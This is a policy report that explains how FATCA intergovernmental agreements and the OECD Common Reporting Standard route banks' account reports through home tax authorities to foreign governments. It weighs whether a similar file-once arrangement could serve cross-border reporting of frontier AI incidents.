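# FATCA Agreements and Automatic Tax Exchange as a Model for Reporting Frontier AI Incidents Once

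## Tax reporting across borders and the problem of duplicate AI incident reports

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law, requires banks and other financial institutions abroad to report accounts held by US persons. An institution that does not report loses 30% of many payments due to it from the United States. In countries that have signed a Model 1 agreement with the United States, banks report to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) uses the same route among many countries. It was developed in 2014 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that sets much of the world's practice on exchanging tax data.

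Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar filing problem. Suppose a company in one country trains a model, a firm in a second country builds a product on it, and the product fails and injures people in a third. Each government may be legally entitled to a report, with its own definition of an incident, form and deadline. The company would rather file once and let its engineers spend the first days on the failure instead of paperwork. Tax authorities have for years used an arrangement in which one report, made at home, satisfies a government abroad. The question is whether the same arrangement could work for AI incidents.

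### How tax authorities share information

A tax authority's powers stop at the border, but many of its taxpayers earn or keep money abroad. To check their returns, it needs information that only another country's authorities can collect. The *home authority* is the one in the country (or state) where the reporting institution is based, and the *receiving authority* is the one abroad that gets the report. When a French bank reports an American customer, for example, the French tax authority is the home authority and the IRS is the receiving authority.

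Every exchange agreement names a *competent authority* on each side, the official body that may send and receive information for its country. According to the OECD's *Model Manual on Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2021), only competent authorities can exchange information, so a tax auditor who wants a foreign bank record may not contact a foreign counterpart directly. The competent authority is often formally the finance minister or the head of the tax service, who delegates the work to a specialist unit. Under the FATCA agreements, the US competent authority is the Secretary of the Treasury or a delegate. The restriction is mainly meant to protect confidentiality, by making one identifiable office on each side accountable for what happens to the data.

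Competent authorities exchange information in several ways. In exchange *on request*, one authority asks another for information, typically for a case already under examination. In *spontaneous* exchange, an authority comes across information that another country's tax office would want and sends it unasked. In *automatic* exchange, one government regularly sends another a fixed set of data without individual requests. Exchange on request is older and still common. According to the OECD manual, members of the Global Forum, the body that reviews countries' tax transparency, received more than 300,000 requests between 2009 and 2020. Automatic exchange operates on a much larger scale, with nearly 100 jurisdictions exchanging data on 84 million accounts in 2019.

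In *Tackling Offshore Tax Evasion*, Gurría (2012), then Secretary-General of the OECD, described to the G20 governments how automatic exchange works. A bank or other payer collects the customer's details and reports them, with the payments made, to its own tax authority. That authority sorts the reports by the customers' countries of residence, then encrypts each bundle and sends it to the country concerned. In 2012 a bundle could still be sent on a CD-ROM by tracked post. The receiving tax authority decrypts the bundle, tries to match each entry with a taxpayer in its own records, and then decides whom to pursue. Because the data are of no use until they are matched, Gurría warned the G20 to judge the practice by the tax compliance that resulted, not by the volume of data sent.

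Automatic exchange was already widespread by then. In an OECD survey that Gurría cited, 85% of the responding countries sent some information automatically, one of them to 70 partners. But exchange on request was still the international standard, and the OECD was not proposing to change that. Requests are weaker because a tax office must already suspect something to make one. Automatic exchange can expose evasion that the tax office had no earlier sign of, which Gurría claimed as one of its main benefits.

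An AI incident does not fit any of these forms neatly. A government cannot request a report on an event it has not heard of, and a yearly bundle of reports would arrive too late to help contain a failure. Spontaneous exchange comes closest, because a single discovery sets it off, but it depends on an official noticing that another country would be interested. A government that wanted to count on hearing about AI incidents would need a system in which a single event triggers the message, as in spontaneous exchange, and the home authority has a standing duty to send it, as in automatic exchange.

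### The bank scandals of 2008 and the statute of 2010

Before FATCA, the United States relied on agreements with individual foreign banks. Under its Qualified Intermediary programme, a bank agreed with the IRS to report on US clients who held US securities. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, made such an agreement in 2000.

In July 2008 the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a six-month inquiry into UBS and LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein. UBS alone had an estimated 19,000 accounts in Switzerland, holding about $18 billion, that US clients had not disclosed to the IRS (*Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Issues Report On Tax Haven Banks*, 2008). The banks had found two ways around the reporting programme. Clients could sell all their US securities, which took them out of its scope and let them keep an undisclosed account, or they could hold the securities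 through a foreign company, trust or foundation, so that no American appeared as the account holder. The subcommittee concluded that these practices did not technically breach the banks' agreements with the IRS.

Federal prosecutors charged UBS with conspiring to defraud the United States, and the bank settled in February 2009. The US Justice Department set out the terms in *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009). UBS agreed to pay $780 million, stop serving US clients with undeclared accounts, and hand over the names of certain customers. Getting those names from one bank took a criminal charge and an order from the Swiss financial regulator.

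Congress closed both of the gaps that the Senate inquiry had described by passing FATCA, which became law on 18 March 2010 as part of a jobs act. FATCA covers an American's account even if the account holds no US securities, and it requires banks to identify the substantial American owners of foreign entities that hold accounts.

### How the 30% withholding tax works

The central provision is section 1471 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the US tax statute. If a foreign financial institution has not met the reporting requirements, anyone making a payment to it from the United States (the "withholding agent") must deduct 30% and send it to the IRS. A noncompliant foreign bank due $1 million in interest on American bonds would receive $700,000.

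The tax applies to the whole payment, regardless of the bank's costs or profit. It covers interest, dividends and other income from US sources. *Treasury Releases FATCA Model Intergovernmental Agreement* (The Tax Adviser, 2012) explains that the 2010 text also covered the gross proceeds from selling securities that produce such income. A bank is unlikely to get the money back. *FATCA Reporting on U.S. Accounts* (Lunder, 2016), a study for the US Congress, notes that an institution can recover an overpayment only where a tax treaty entitles it to a rate below 30%, and that the IRS pays no interest on the refund.

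To avoid the tax, a bank had to sign an agreement with the IRS to identify accounts that belonged to Americans and report each year the holder's name, address and taxpayer number, the account number, the balance, and the money that had gone in and out. Congress exempted an individual's deposits at a bank if they totaled no more than $50,000. The bank also had to impose the 30% tax on certain payments to its own "recalcitrant" customers, meaning those who refused to supply the necessary information. It had to do the same with payments to other banks that had not complied, which put pressure on those banks to comply.

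The IRS did not need any power over a bank in Zurich or Tokyo, because a payer subject to US law made the deduction in the United States. In theory, a foreign bank could refuse to comply and accept the loss. Lunder quotes a commentator's judgement that most foreign banks had to comply in practice, because US banks were too important to global finance to avoid.

### Why the bank's report had to go home first

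Many banks could not lawfully comply with FATCA because bank secrecy or data protection laws in their countries prohibited them from giving customers' details to a foreign government. Lunder cites legal scholars who had examined possible conflicts with the laws of Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, Mexico and Canada. A bank in that position had to choose between breaking the law at home by reporting and losing 30% of its US payments by not reporting.

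Congress anticipated that foreign law might bar banks from reporting, so FATCA required them to ask each customer for a waiver and to close the account of anyone who refused. But closing an account could also be unlawful. The *Joint Statement regarding an Intergovernmental Approach to Improving International Tax Compliance*, issued in February 2012 by the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, acknowledged that institutions might be legally unable to meet the requirements on reporting, withholding and account closure.

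The six governments proposed that banks report to their own tax authorities instead of directly to the IRS. Each partner country would pass a law requiring its banks to identify American accounts and report them to its tax authority, so the banks would be obeying domestic law and would not have to disclose anything to a foreign state. The authority would then send the data to the IRS under a tax treaty that already allowed such exchanges. In return, the United States would stop applying the withholding tax to the partner's banks, no longer require each of them to sign a separate agreement with the IRS, and send back information on accounts that the partner's residents held in America. It could give up the withholding tax because, in the words of the statement, the aim of FATCA was "to achieve reporting, not to collect withholding tax".

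On 26 July 2012 the Treasury published the *Model Intergovernmental Agreement to Improve Tax Compliance and to Implement FATCA*, whose clauses later became the Model 1 agreements. The five European governments had helped to write it, and in a *Joint Communique* with the United States they called for other countries to make similar agreements. The model had two versions. Schreiber (2012), in *Treasury releases model intergovernmental agreement for FATCA*, explained that the United States would send data back only under the reciprocal version, which it reserved for countries that had a suitable treaty with it and that it trusted to keep the data confidential. Under the other version, only the partner country would send data.

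The FATCA agreements were meant to remove a legal conflict and cut banks' costs, and the preamble to the model text mentions both purposes. In *United States and G5 Countries Release Model Intergovernmental Agreement* (2012), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the model to eliminate or substantially reduce conflicts with local rules on bank secrecy, data protection and privacy. The preamble also mentions duplicate reporting, but only in recognising that the United States needed to coordinate FATCA with the other US tax reports the same banks already filed. In 2012 there was no effort to merge several foreign governments' demands into one form, because only the United States was making such a demand.

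The 2012 negotiations are therefore good evidence that governments will reroute a report when companies cannot lawfully file it abroad, but weaker evidence that they would do so only to spare companies some repetition. However, the six governments had also promised to work towards common reporting standards, and others soon joined them. In April 2013, according to the OECD, the G20 finance ministers endorsed automatic exchange as the expected new standard, and the CRS followed a year later.

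### The same question for AI incidents

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are identified in law by the computing power used in training or by revenue. A *reportable incident* is an event involving an AI model that a developer must report by law, and the definition varies between laws. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted such reporting duties. Unlike a bank, which reports on its customers, a developer reports on its own product and possibly on its own mistakes.

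There are three views on how AI incident reports should reach governments. Under *home filing with forwarding*, the developer would report once to its home authority, which would pass the report to the other governments concerned. Under *direct filing*, the developer would report separately to every authority with a claim to the report. Under the third view, governments would either set up a *shared portal* that sends one submission to several authorities at once or replace the separate duties with a single law.

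## How a FATCA Model 1 agreement carries a bank's report to the IRS

Banks in roughly 100 countries and territories already file reports on their American customers with the local tax authority, which forwards them to the IRS. The US Treasury's template for the reciprocal version of the agreement, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), sets out the steps, though negotiators could adapt it to each partner. A French Senate bill described France's agreement as broadly in line with the template.

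The agreement binds only the two governments. The bank's duty to report comes from national law, so a French bank that fails to report an American customer breaks French law, and French officials decide the penalty.

### Covered institutions and their registration

Four kinds of business count as financial institutions: those that take deposits, those that hold financial assets for other people, investment managers and funds, and insurers whose policies build up a cash value or pay an annuity. A firm belongs to the second group only if that work brings in at least 20% of its gross income. Some institutions are exempt because Americans are unlikely to use them to evade tax. If a partner country wants to exempt an institution that misses one of the standard conditions, *Model 1 IGA Annex II* (2013) requires the country to show that some other rule gives equal assurance that the risk is low.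 The American and French competent authorities also agreed to exempt certain French entities, in an arrangement the IRS published.

Each branch of a bank reports to its "home" government, meaning the government of the country where the account is held, even if the group's headquarters are elsewhere. The French agreement covers the Paris branch of a Japanese bank but not the New York branch of a French one. A banking group with branches in ten Model 1 countries therefore reports in all ten, each time on the accounts at the local branch. Letting an AI developer file once for its whole worldwide business would go further than these agreements do for banks.

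Each reporting institution must also register on an IRS website, so even a Model 1 bank has some direct contact with the American authorities. The IRS gives it a Global Intermediary Identification Number (GIIN) and adds its name to a public list, which a payer in the United States can check before deciding whether to withhold 30%. Under the IRS's *Competent Authority Arrangement* with the United Kingdom, the IRS tells the British authority each year which British institutions have registered, so the authority can work out whose report is missing.

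### How a bank identifies American customers

*Model 1 IGA Annex I* (2014) sets different review rules for old and new accounts. When an individual opens an account on or after 1 July 2014, the bank must ask for a signed statement of where the customer is resident for tax. It then checks whether the statement is plausible given the documents it collected at opening, including those that anti-money-laundering rules require. An American citizen counts as a US resident for this purpose even if she lives and pays tax elsewhere, and the bank must also obtain her US taxpayer number. A deposit account needs no review until its balance exceeds $50,000 at the end of a year.

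Banks could not ask every existing customer for a new statement, so for accounts already open on 30 June 2014 the work depends on the balance:

| Balance on 30 June 2014 (individual's account) | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 (up to $250,000 for cash-value insurance and annuities) | Nothing |
| Above that, up to $1 million | Search its electronic records for signs of a US connection, by 30 June 2016 |
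| Above $1 million | Search electronic records, search paper files where the database is incomplete, and ask the customer's relationship manager, by 30 June 2015 |

The signs include US citizenship or residence; a US birthplace, address or telephone number; a standing order to send money to a US account; and a power of attorney for someone with a US address. A sign is not proof, so someone born in Chicago who is no longer American can avoid being reported by signing a statement to that effect, showing a foreign passport, and producing either a certificate of loss of nationality or a reasonable explanation for not having one.

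If a foreign entity, such as a company or trust, holds the account, the bank may also have to look for Americans who control the entity and report them by name. The bank does not have to review an entity's account that held $250,000 or less in June 2014 until the balance passes $1 million.

Where national law allows, a bank may ignore the thresholds and review every account, which can be cheaper than sorting customers by balance.

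### The data that each government sends

Under Model 1A both governments send data, but the partner country sends more:

| Item | Partner country to the IRS | United States to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Name, address and US taxpayer number, including those of Americans who control a foreign entity | Name, address and the partner's taxpayer number |
| Account | Account number, and the institution's name and number | The same |
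| Balance | At year-end, or just before closure | Not required |
| Interest | Gross interest on deposits and securities accounts | Gross interest on deposits |
| Dividends and other income | All, for securities accounts | US-source income only; other income only where US law already requires a report |
| Proceeds from selling securities | Gross proceeds | Not required |

The United States also reports on fewer accounts. It reports a deposit only if the account belongs to an individual and earns more than $10 of interest in the year, so it does not report a French company's cash in an American bank. The agreement also does not require American banks to identify the French people who control a company or trust that holds an account.

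In Article 6, the US government acknowledged the need for "equivalent levels" of exchange and committed to pursue the regulations and support the legislation needed to reach them. It set no date for doing so, although the two governments were to consult before the end of 2016 on amending the agreement. In an understanding with France that the US Treasury published, the United States agreed to add account balances once American law authorised it to collect them, which required legislation that France could not compel Congress to pass.

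Banks in partner countries could phase in their reports over three years. For 2014 they reported only identities, account numbers and balances. They added income for 2015 and sale proceeds for 2016.

### How the file travels

The home authority has nine months from the end of the calendar year to send the data, so information for 2025 is due by 30 September 2026. The bank must file earlier, by a date its own government sets.

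Officials then had to agree on the technical details that the treaty text left open. The template requires the two competent authorities to conclude an arrangement on procedure. The IRS announced the first two, with Australia and the United Kingdom, on 24 September 2015, six days before the first files were due (IRS, *U.S. Signs Competent Authority Arrangements with Australia and the United Kingdom*, 2015). Both arrangements treated 2014 and 2015 as a transition period, in which the authorities would take good-faith efforts into account before enforcing the rules (Nevius, *U.S. Enters First Agreements Implementing Automatic Information Exchange*, 2015). Law Insider's *Competent Authority Arrangement* (2016) records the text of a French arrangement that existed by April 2016.

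Under the British arrangement, the authorities use a common file format, the FATCA XML schema, which fixes the name and position of every item so that a computer can read the file. They send the files through the International Data Exchange Service (IDES), an IRS system for transmitting data between governments and institutions. The IRS counts a file as received on the day the British authority successfully uploads it. Names in a non-Latin alphabet must be written in Latin letters.

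The receiving authority should report within 15 days whether it could process the file. In the United States, a program called the International Compliance Management Model (ICMM) generates this notice automatically. A notice of success confirms only that the file arrived and was readable. The IRS may later find that the contents are wrong or incomplete, and missing taxpayer numbers became a persistent problem.

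The British authority may instead choose to have banks upload their files to IDES themselves. The IRS does not receive a file until the British authority has approved and released it. This option combines home filing with a shared portal, so the bank submits only once. Designers of an AI incident scheme could copy it, because it would spare the home authority the work of collecting and repackaging reports while still letting it check them or hold them back.

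### What the bank gains

The United States treats a Model 1 bank as compliant and exempts it from the withholding tax if the bank identifies its American accounts, reports them to its own government every year and registers with the IRS. For 2015 and 2016, the bank also had to report its payments to noncompliant institutions. If it passes on American income to such an institution, it must either withhold the tax itself or give the payer of that income the information needed to withhold it, depending on the bank's status with the IRS.

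Under a Model 1 agreement, the bank does not have to withhold tax from customers who refuse to cooperate, or close their accounts, provided the IRS receives the required data on those accounts. This removed the conflict with national laws against closing accounts.

A bank can also keep its good standing if a subsidiary or branch operates in a country that prevents it from complying. The bank must treat the subsidiary or branch as noncompliant, identify it as such to payers, and not use it to get around the rules.

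Article 7 of the template also helps keep the bilateral agreements alike. If the United States grants one partner better terms for its banks, other partners with equivalent duties automatically get the same terms unless they decline. Without this clause, a bank's duties could have depended on how well its government bargained.

### Who can question or punish the bank

If the IRS finds a mistake in a French bank's data, it writes to the French competent authority. The French authority uses French law to obtain a correction, imposes any penalty and sends the corrected data back. A bank that notices its own error also sends the correction to its home authority, which should forward the amended report as soon as practicable.

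For more serious failures, the receiving authority may find "significant non-compliance". Under the British arrangement, it could do so if a bank fails to report, fails to withhold where the agreement requires it, or leaves a minor error uncorrected. For an uncorrected minor error, the IRS would ordinarily wait at least 120 days after its error notice before making the finding, and the two authorities expect to consult first. The home authority then has 18 months to resolve the problem. If it does not, the United States must treat the bank as nonparticipating. The IRS can then take the bank off its public list, and American payers may have to withhold 30%.

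The process is slow. Suppose the IRS sends the British authority an error notice on 15 October 2026. The IRS would not ordinarily find significant non-compliance before 12 February 2027, and if it gave notice of the finding that day, the bank could keep its status until 12 August 2028. Tax officials can tolerate a delay of nearly two years because they can still collect unpaid tax afterwards, but a government waiting for details of a dangerous AI failure would need a much faster remedy.

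The agreement does not let the IRS fine the bank. The IRS's only direct sanction is to remove the bank's compliant status, and the home authority has the first chance to correct the problem. The British arrangement allows the IRS to find significant non-compliance whether the bank or the British authority is at fault. A bank that filed correctly and on time could therefore, in principle, lose its status because officials failed to send the file. A developer considering home filing for AI incidents would want to know whether its duty ended when it filed at home or only when the report reached the other governments.

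### The non-reciprocal version and Model 2

The bank's position is essentially the same under the non-reciprocal version, Model 1B. The United States sends nothing back, so *Model 1B IGA Non-Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014) leaves out the list of American data and the preamble's commitment to equivalent exchange. A country can sign a version of 1B even if it has no tax treaty or information exchange agreement with the United States. According to the IRS's *FATCA information for governments*, the United States assesses a 1A partner's safeguards before exchanging data with it, with the help of a workbook that the partner completes.

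Under Model 2, the bank files directly with the IRS. Its government agrees to direct and enable it to do so, which removes the legal obstacle. The bank registers and agrees to comply with the IRS's standard contract for foreign institutions. According to the IRS rules that Tax Notes reproduces, this contract generally does not apply to Model 1 banks, except for certain branches outside Model 1 countries.

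Model 2 still involves the partner government when a customer with an older account refuses to let the bank send her details to the IRS. The bank then reports only combined figures for all such customers, and the IRS can use these to make a "group request" to the government for details of the whole group. A Model 2 clause in Law Insider's *Significant Non-Compliance*, a collection of contract clauses, gives a bank 12 months to fix a serious failure, compared with 18 under Model 1.

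Model 1 is far more common than Model 2. In August 2026 the table on the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page listed 114 jurisdictions, although its printed total was 113. Of these, 100 had Model 1 agreements and 14 had Model 2 agreements, including Japan, Hong Kong and Switzerland. Ninety-four of the Model 1 agreements and nine of the Model 2 agreements were in force. The other 11 jurisdictions, including China, had signed an agreement or reached one in substance, and the United States treated it as being in effect. The table does not show how many Model 1 agreements are reciprocal.

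Switzerland has signed a Model 1 agreement to replace its Model 2 agreement, moving its banks from direct filing to home filing. The change will take effect in 2028 at the earliest, a year later than planned, according to KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026). The switch is modest support for the view that home filing is preferable, because it is one government's decision and the Swiss also stand to receive American data under a reciprocal agreement.

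### One customer and one reporting year

France signed its agreement in November 2013 (The Tax Adviser, 2013), and it has been in force since October 2014. Suppose an American teacher living in Lyon opens a savings account and a securities account at a French bank on 3 March 2025. The bank asks for her tax residence. She says she is a US citizen and gives her taxpayer number, and the bank checks her answer against her passport. From that day it treats both accounts as reportable, subject to the $50,000 threshold for deposits.

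On 31 December 2025 the savings account holds €90,000, well above the threshold, and has earned €1,800 in interest. The securities account is worth €200,000. During the year it received €5,000 in dividends, and the teacher sold shares for €30,000. The bank's report on her contains her name, address and US taxpayer number, the two account numbers, the bank's name and GIIN, and these five amounts, marked as euros.

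The bank prepares the file in 2026 to the French tax authority's technical specification, impots.gouv.fr's *Cahier des charges FATCA v5.3* (2026), which the authority last revised on 17 April to update the XML version. Suppose the bank submits the file on 10 June through Télé-TD, the authority's online service for third-party filers. The service closes on 15 November 2026, about a month earlier than usual, according to KPMG (2026). This is still after France's deadline for sending the year's data, which presumably leaves room for late or corrected files.

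The French authority checks the file and uploads it to IDES with other banks' files on, say, 15 September, two weeks before the deadline. The data reach the United States eight and a half months after the end of the year they describe and more than 18 months after the teacher opened her accounts. If the French arrangement follows the British terms, the IRS must confirm by 30 September that it could process the file. IRS staff can then compare the €1,800 and €5,000 with the income on the teacher's American tax return.

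The bank has sent nothing about her to the IRS, and payments from the United States reach it in full.

### The filing that disappears

Without the agreement, the French bank would have had to send the teacher's account details to the IRS every year, in addition to whatever it had to file with the French tax authority. Under Model 1, a single filing with the French authority meets both French and American reporting requirements.

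The bank still prepares a separate file to American specifications. The agreement does not merge that file with the bank's other French tax returns, and a bank that has a qualified intermediary agreement with the IRS must still meet its duties under it. The bank therefore saves less on data collection than on dealing with a second authority, because it answers to one office, faces one set of penalties and signs no foreign contract.

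The saving also applies to only one foreign government. If the same bank has a customer who lives in Germany, France's agreement with the United States does not get her details to the German tax authority. France and Germany need a separate arrangement for that.

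## How the Common Reporting Standard sends one filing to many tax authorities

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), the French bank reports its German customer to the French tax authority, which sends her details to Germany. The same yearly file covers customers who live in Japan or Brazil, and the French authority sends each country the data on its own residents. In 2025 France sent data to 87 countries and territories, according to the OECD's *Exchanges of information under the AEOI Standard* (2026). The standard lets one domestic filing serve dozens of foreign governments, rather than the single one served by a Model 1 agreement.

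### Residence instead of citizenship

The OECD built the standard on FATCA because governments and businesses urged it to. An OECD official told the trade magazine International Tax Review, in *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard*, that the FATCA rules needed changes before many countries could use them. The most obvious change was to drop reporting based on citizenship, because very few countries other than the United States tax their citizens wherever they live. Reporting under the standard depends only on tax residence, meaning the country that may tax a person because she lives there or has a similar tie to it.

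Under FATCA, the French bank used by the American teacher in Lyon reports her account to the IRS because she is a US citizen. Under the standard, the bank does not report her to any foreign government, because she is a French resident with a French account. If she opened an account in Munich, the German bank would report it under the standard, and the data would go to France.

The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Information in Tax Matters* (2018), a handbook for officials, divides the standard into rules for banks, a model agreement between governments, commentaries on both, and technical guidance that includes a common file format. Strictly, "CRS" means only the rules for banks, but the name now commonly covers the whole system. The rules for banks take effect only when a country writes them into its own law, with its own penalties. The standard has no equivalent of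 FATCA's 30% withholding tax.

Banks check customers much as they do under FATCA, but for older accounts of up to $1 million they may generally rely on the home address in their files if documents support it. The OECD took this rule from an earlier European Union scheme for taxing savings. The standard has no minimum balance for individuals, so a bank must report an account holding €300 if its owner lives in a partner country.

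Countries may still vary some of the rules. According to the OECD handbook, a country whose banks already report average balances may keep that measure instead of the year-end balance, and one that already uses a reporting period other than the calendar year may keep that period. Most of these options exist to save banks money, but a group working in several countries cannot assume that the same file will meet the rules in all of them.

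### How two countries become partners

A government that requires banks to collect data needs separate legal authority to send the data abroad. For FATCA, the United States negotiated with its partners one at a time. By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions (countries, and territories such as Jersey with their own tax systems) had begun exchanging data under the Common Reporting Standard, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). They would have needed 6,670 agreements if each pair had signed its own.

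The overwhelming majority of exchanges under the Common Reporting Standard rest on two multilateral agreements, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters is a treaty that permits its members to exchange tax information, but they must agree on a procedure before they exchange it automatically. The Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement sets that procedure, including what data to send and by when.

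Two countries that have signed both texts must still activate the link between them. Each competent authority tells the OECD's secretariat that its country's laws are ready and names the partners with which it wants to exchange data. The link becomes active only when each side has named the other. The OECD lists active links on a web page, *Automatic Exchange of Information*, which also covers links based on European Union law, such as the one between France and Germany, and on bilateral treaties that governments have reported to the secretariat. Some links run one way. For instance, a territory with no income tax may send data without asking for any in return.

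In 2014, around 100 jurisdictions gave up part of their freedom to choose partners by committing to exchange data with every interested jurisdiction that met the required confidentiality standards. The Global Forum monitors whether they keep this commitment.

A similar agreement for AI incidents would let governments join at different times without renegotiating the text, but it would leave gaps. If a developer's home country had an active link with Japan but not with India, the developer would still need to report to India directly if Indian law required it. Developers would therefore need a public, current list of active links, like the one banks' governments have now.

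### How the home authority splits the file

Each customer record in a bank's file includes every country where the customer is resident for tax. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2017) also requires the customer's name, address, taxpayer number, and date and place of birth. The account details listed in Mondaq's *CRS 2.0 And CARF Explained* are essentially the same as those that partner countries send under FATCA.

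Suppose the French bank's file contains ten records. Four are for residents of Germany, three for residents of Japan and two for residents of Brazil. The tenth is for a customer resident in both Germany and Japan. The French authority checks the file and groups its records by country of residence with those from every other French bank. Germany receives five records from this bank's file, Japan four and Brazil two. The authority sends eleven records although the bank filed ten, because the customer with two residences appears in two messages.

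Banks can report to their home tax authority, and tax authorities to each other, in the same file format, an XML schema like FATCA's. The OECD's *Common Reporting Standard User Guide* (2017) describes a field for the reporting institution's identification number, which is mandatory when a bank files at home but is not used between authorities. Another field gives the country where the bank maintains the account. Because the format is the same, a national authority does not have to convert a bank's report before sending it abroad. It mainly has to check the records, sort them and put a new header on each bundle.

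The authority has nine months from the end of the year to send the bundles, as under FATCA. It encrypts them and sends them through the Common Transmission System, which the Global Forum manages and all participating jurisdictions use. The French authority can therefore send bundles to Brazil and Japan by the same route, without a separate connection to each. The recipient replies with a status message, also in a standard format, that lists any errors. If the recipient rejects a file, the OECD expects the sender to fix and resend it.

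Officials can sort accounts by country of residence without judging who would be interested in each one. Reports of AI incidents would have no similar country field unless the law required developers to list the affected countries, and a developer may not know them in the first days after a failure. A company that releases model weights for anyone to download might never know them all. The home authority would have to decide where each report should go or send every report to every partner. Sending everything would be simpler, but it would reveal sensitive details to governments with no stake in the incident.

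### Why banks often record every foreign resident

Many countries ask banks to identify the residence of all customers, not just those from countries that already exchange data with the bank's own. This is usually called the *wider approach*. The Cayman Islands government's *The Tax Information Authority (International Tax Compliance) (Common Reporting Standard) Regulations, 2015* (2015), for example, require institutions to have procedures that identify each jurisdiction in which an account holder is resident. In some countries the bank keeps the information until the customer's country becomes an exchange partner, and in others it reports all foreign residents at once and leaves the tax authority to filter them.

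The main reason is that the list of partners keeps changing. Greece publishes one list of countries whose residents its banks must report and another of participating countries, which banks use when checking customers. Dnews' *Αλλάζει ο κατάλογος Δηλωτέων και Συμμετεχουσών Δικαιοδοσιών* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a revision published in May 2026. The revision added Armenia, Belize, Moldova, Uganda and Ukraine for the exchanges of 2025 and removed Curaçao, which had suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its data protection arrangements. For the exchanges of 2026, it added Rwanda and Senegal, with data for both 2024 and 2025.

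A Greek bank that had never asked which of its customers lived in Rwanda would therefore have had to work that out for a year that had ended 17 months earlier, whereas a bank that had recorded every customer's residence from the start could pull out the Rwandan records. Britain revises its list in a similar way, through a notice with the force of law. HMRC's *Notice made under regulation 1(3)(b) of the International Tax Compliance Regulations 2015* (2026) took effect on 12 May 2026 and covers the arrangements Britain had entered into by 15 April.

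The wider approach reduces customers' privacy, because banks collect details that might never be sent to a foreign government. However, banks don't have to go back to millions of customers each time a country joins. The equivalent for AI would be a report to the home authority with enough detail for any likely partner, which the authority could later use to inform a government that joined after the incident.

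### The scale of the exchanges

In 2024, tax authorities exchanged information on 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's announcement from New Delhi. The number of accounts has roughly doubled from 84 million in 2019. Another 13 jurisdictions have committed to start exchanging information by 2028.

No worldwide total for 2025 has appeared, but the tax news site RegFollower reports that tax authorities in 15 Asian jurisdictions received data on 76 million foreign accounts holding €4.1 trillion that year. Developing countries receive much more data than they send. In 2024 they sent data on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion and received data on 53 million worth €2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026).

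The network has also become denser. France sent data to 62 partners in 2018 and 87 in 2025. Over the same period, Switzerland went from 36 partners to 83 and Türkiye from one to 86. Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain had the most in 2025, with 90 each. The OECD table for 2025 adds up to about 8,600 one-way links from 110 sending jurisdictions, an average of about 79 partners each. These counts include links on which the sender had no accounts to report, so they measure the network's reach better than the volume of data exchanged.

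The same table also shows failures. Seychelles sent data to 63 partners in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 69 in 2022, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines is listed with zero in both 2020 and 2021. According to the OECD, totals can fall because of delays or because recipients reject files over technical problems, and a late exchange may count towards a later year. After an AI incident, a similar breakdown at the home authority could leave dozens of governments uninformed while the harm continued, and the developer, having filed on time, might not know.

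### What the OECD has added since 2023

The OECD and the G20 finished revising the standard in 2023. The amended version covers certain electronic money products and central bank digital currencies, according to the OECD's *Consolidated text of the Common Reporting Standard* (2025). It also covers indirect investments in crypto-assets through derivatives or funds, and strengthens the checks that banks must make.

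Changing rules shared by more than 100 governments takes years. The Global Forum set 2027 as the normal date for the first exchanges under the amended standard and allowed up to three more years for countries that needed time to change their laws. According to the OECD peer review, 84 of 124 jurisdictions planned to start in 2027 and the other 40 intended to use the extra time. Countries also have to agree to the changes with each other through an addendum to the multilateral agreement. The original agreement already expected countries to update their laws as the standard changed, according to the text of the addendum in a Hungarian government (2025) bill. They still had to sign the addendum, and more than 60 had done so by late 2025.

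All participating governments are due to adopt a new version of the file format in 2027, including those that will apply the new rules later. Adopting the format separately from the rules lets a country that has changed its law exchange data with one that has not. Governments that shared a definition of an AI incident would probably have to revise it as the technology changed, and the tax timetable of four to seven years from agreement to full use would be far too slow for them. A common format that could carry both old and new definitions would at least let some countries adopt a new definition before others.

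People can hold crypto-assets without a bank, so the OECD wrote a separate Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Under it, businesses that provide crypto services report to their home authority, which will pass the data to the customer's country of residence. By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to the framework, and the first exchanges are due in 2027. In the same month, RegFollower (2025) reported that 26 jurisdictions had signed up to exchange information on property that people own abroad. The title of the property framework limits it to "readily available" information, which suggests that governments will mostly send what their own records already contain.

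The OECD's *Tax Transparency Resource Centre*, a catalogue of its legal texts and guidance, lists separate multilateral agreements and file formats for bank accounts, crypto-assets, income earned through digital platforms, and the global minimum tax. These schemes share the treaty and the general method, but a business covered by two of them must still prepare two reports.

### Why FATCA remains a separate filing

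The United States has not joined the standard, and the OECD's tables mention the country only in a note about its exchanges under FATCA. Reporting under the standard does not satisfy US law, so a bank that complies fully with the standard but files nothing under FATCA can still lose 30% of its US payments.

The French bank therefore sends its tax authority one file for the IRS and another for everyone else. The two systems differ in several ways that make a merger difficult:

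| | FATCA, Model 1 | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals reported | US citizens, wherever they live, and US residents | Residents of partner countries |
| Minimum balance | $50,000 for deposits and for most older accounts | None for individuals |
| Receiving authority | IRS | Tax authority in each country of residence |
| Legal basis | Agreement with the United States | Mostly the multilateral convention and agreement |
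| Transmission | IDES, run by the IRS | Common Transmission System |
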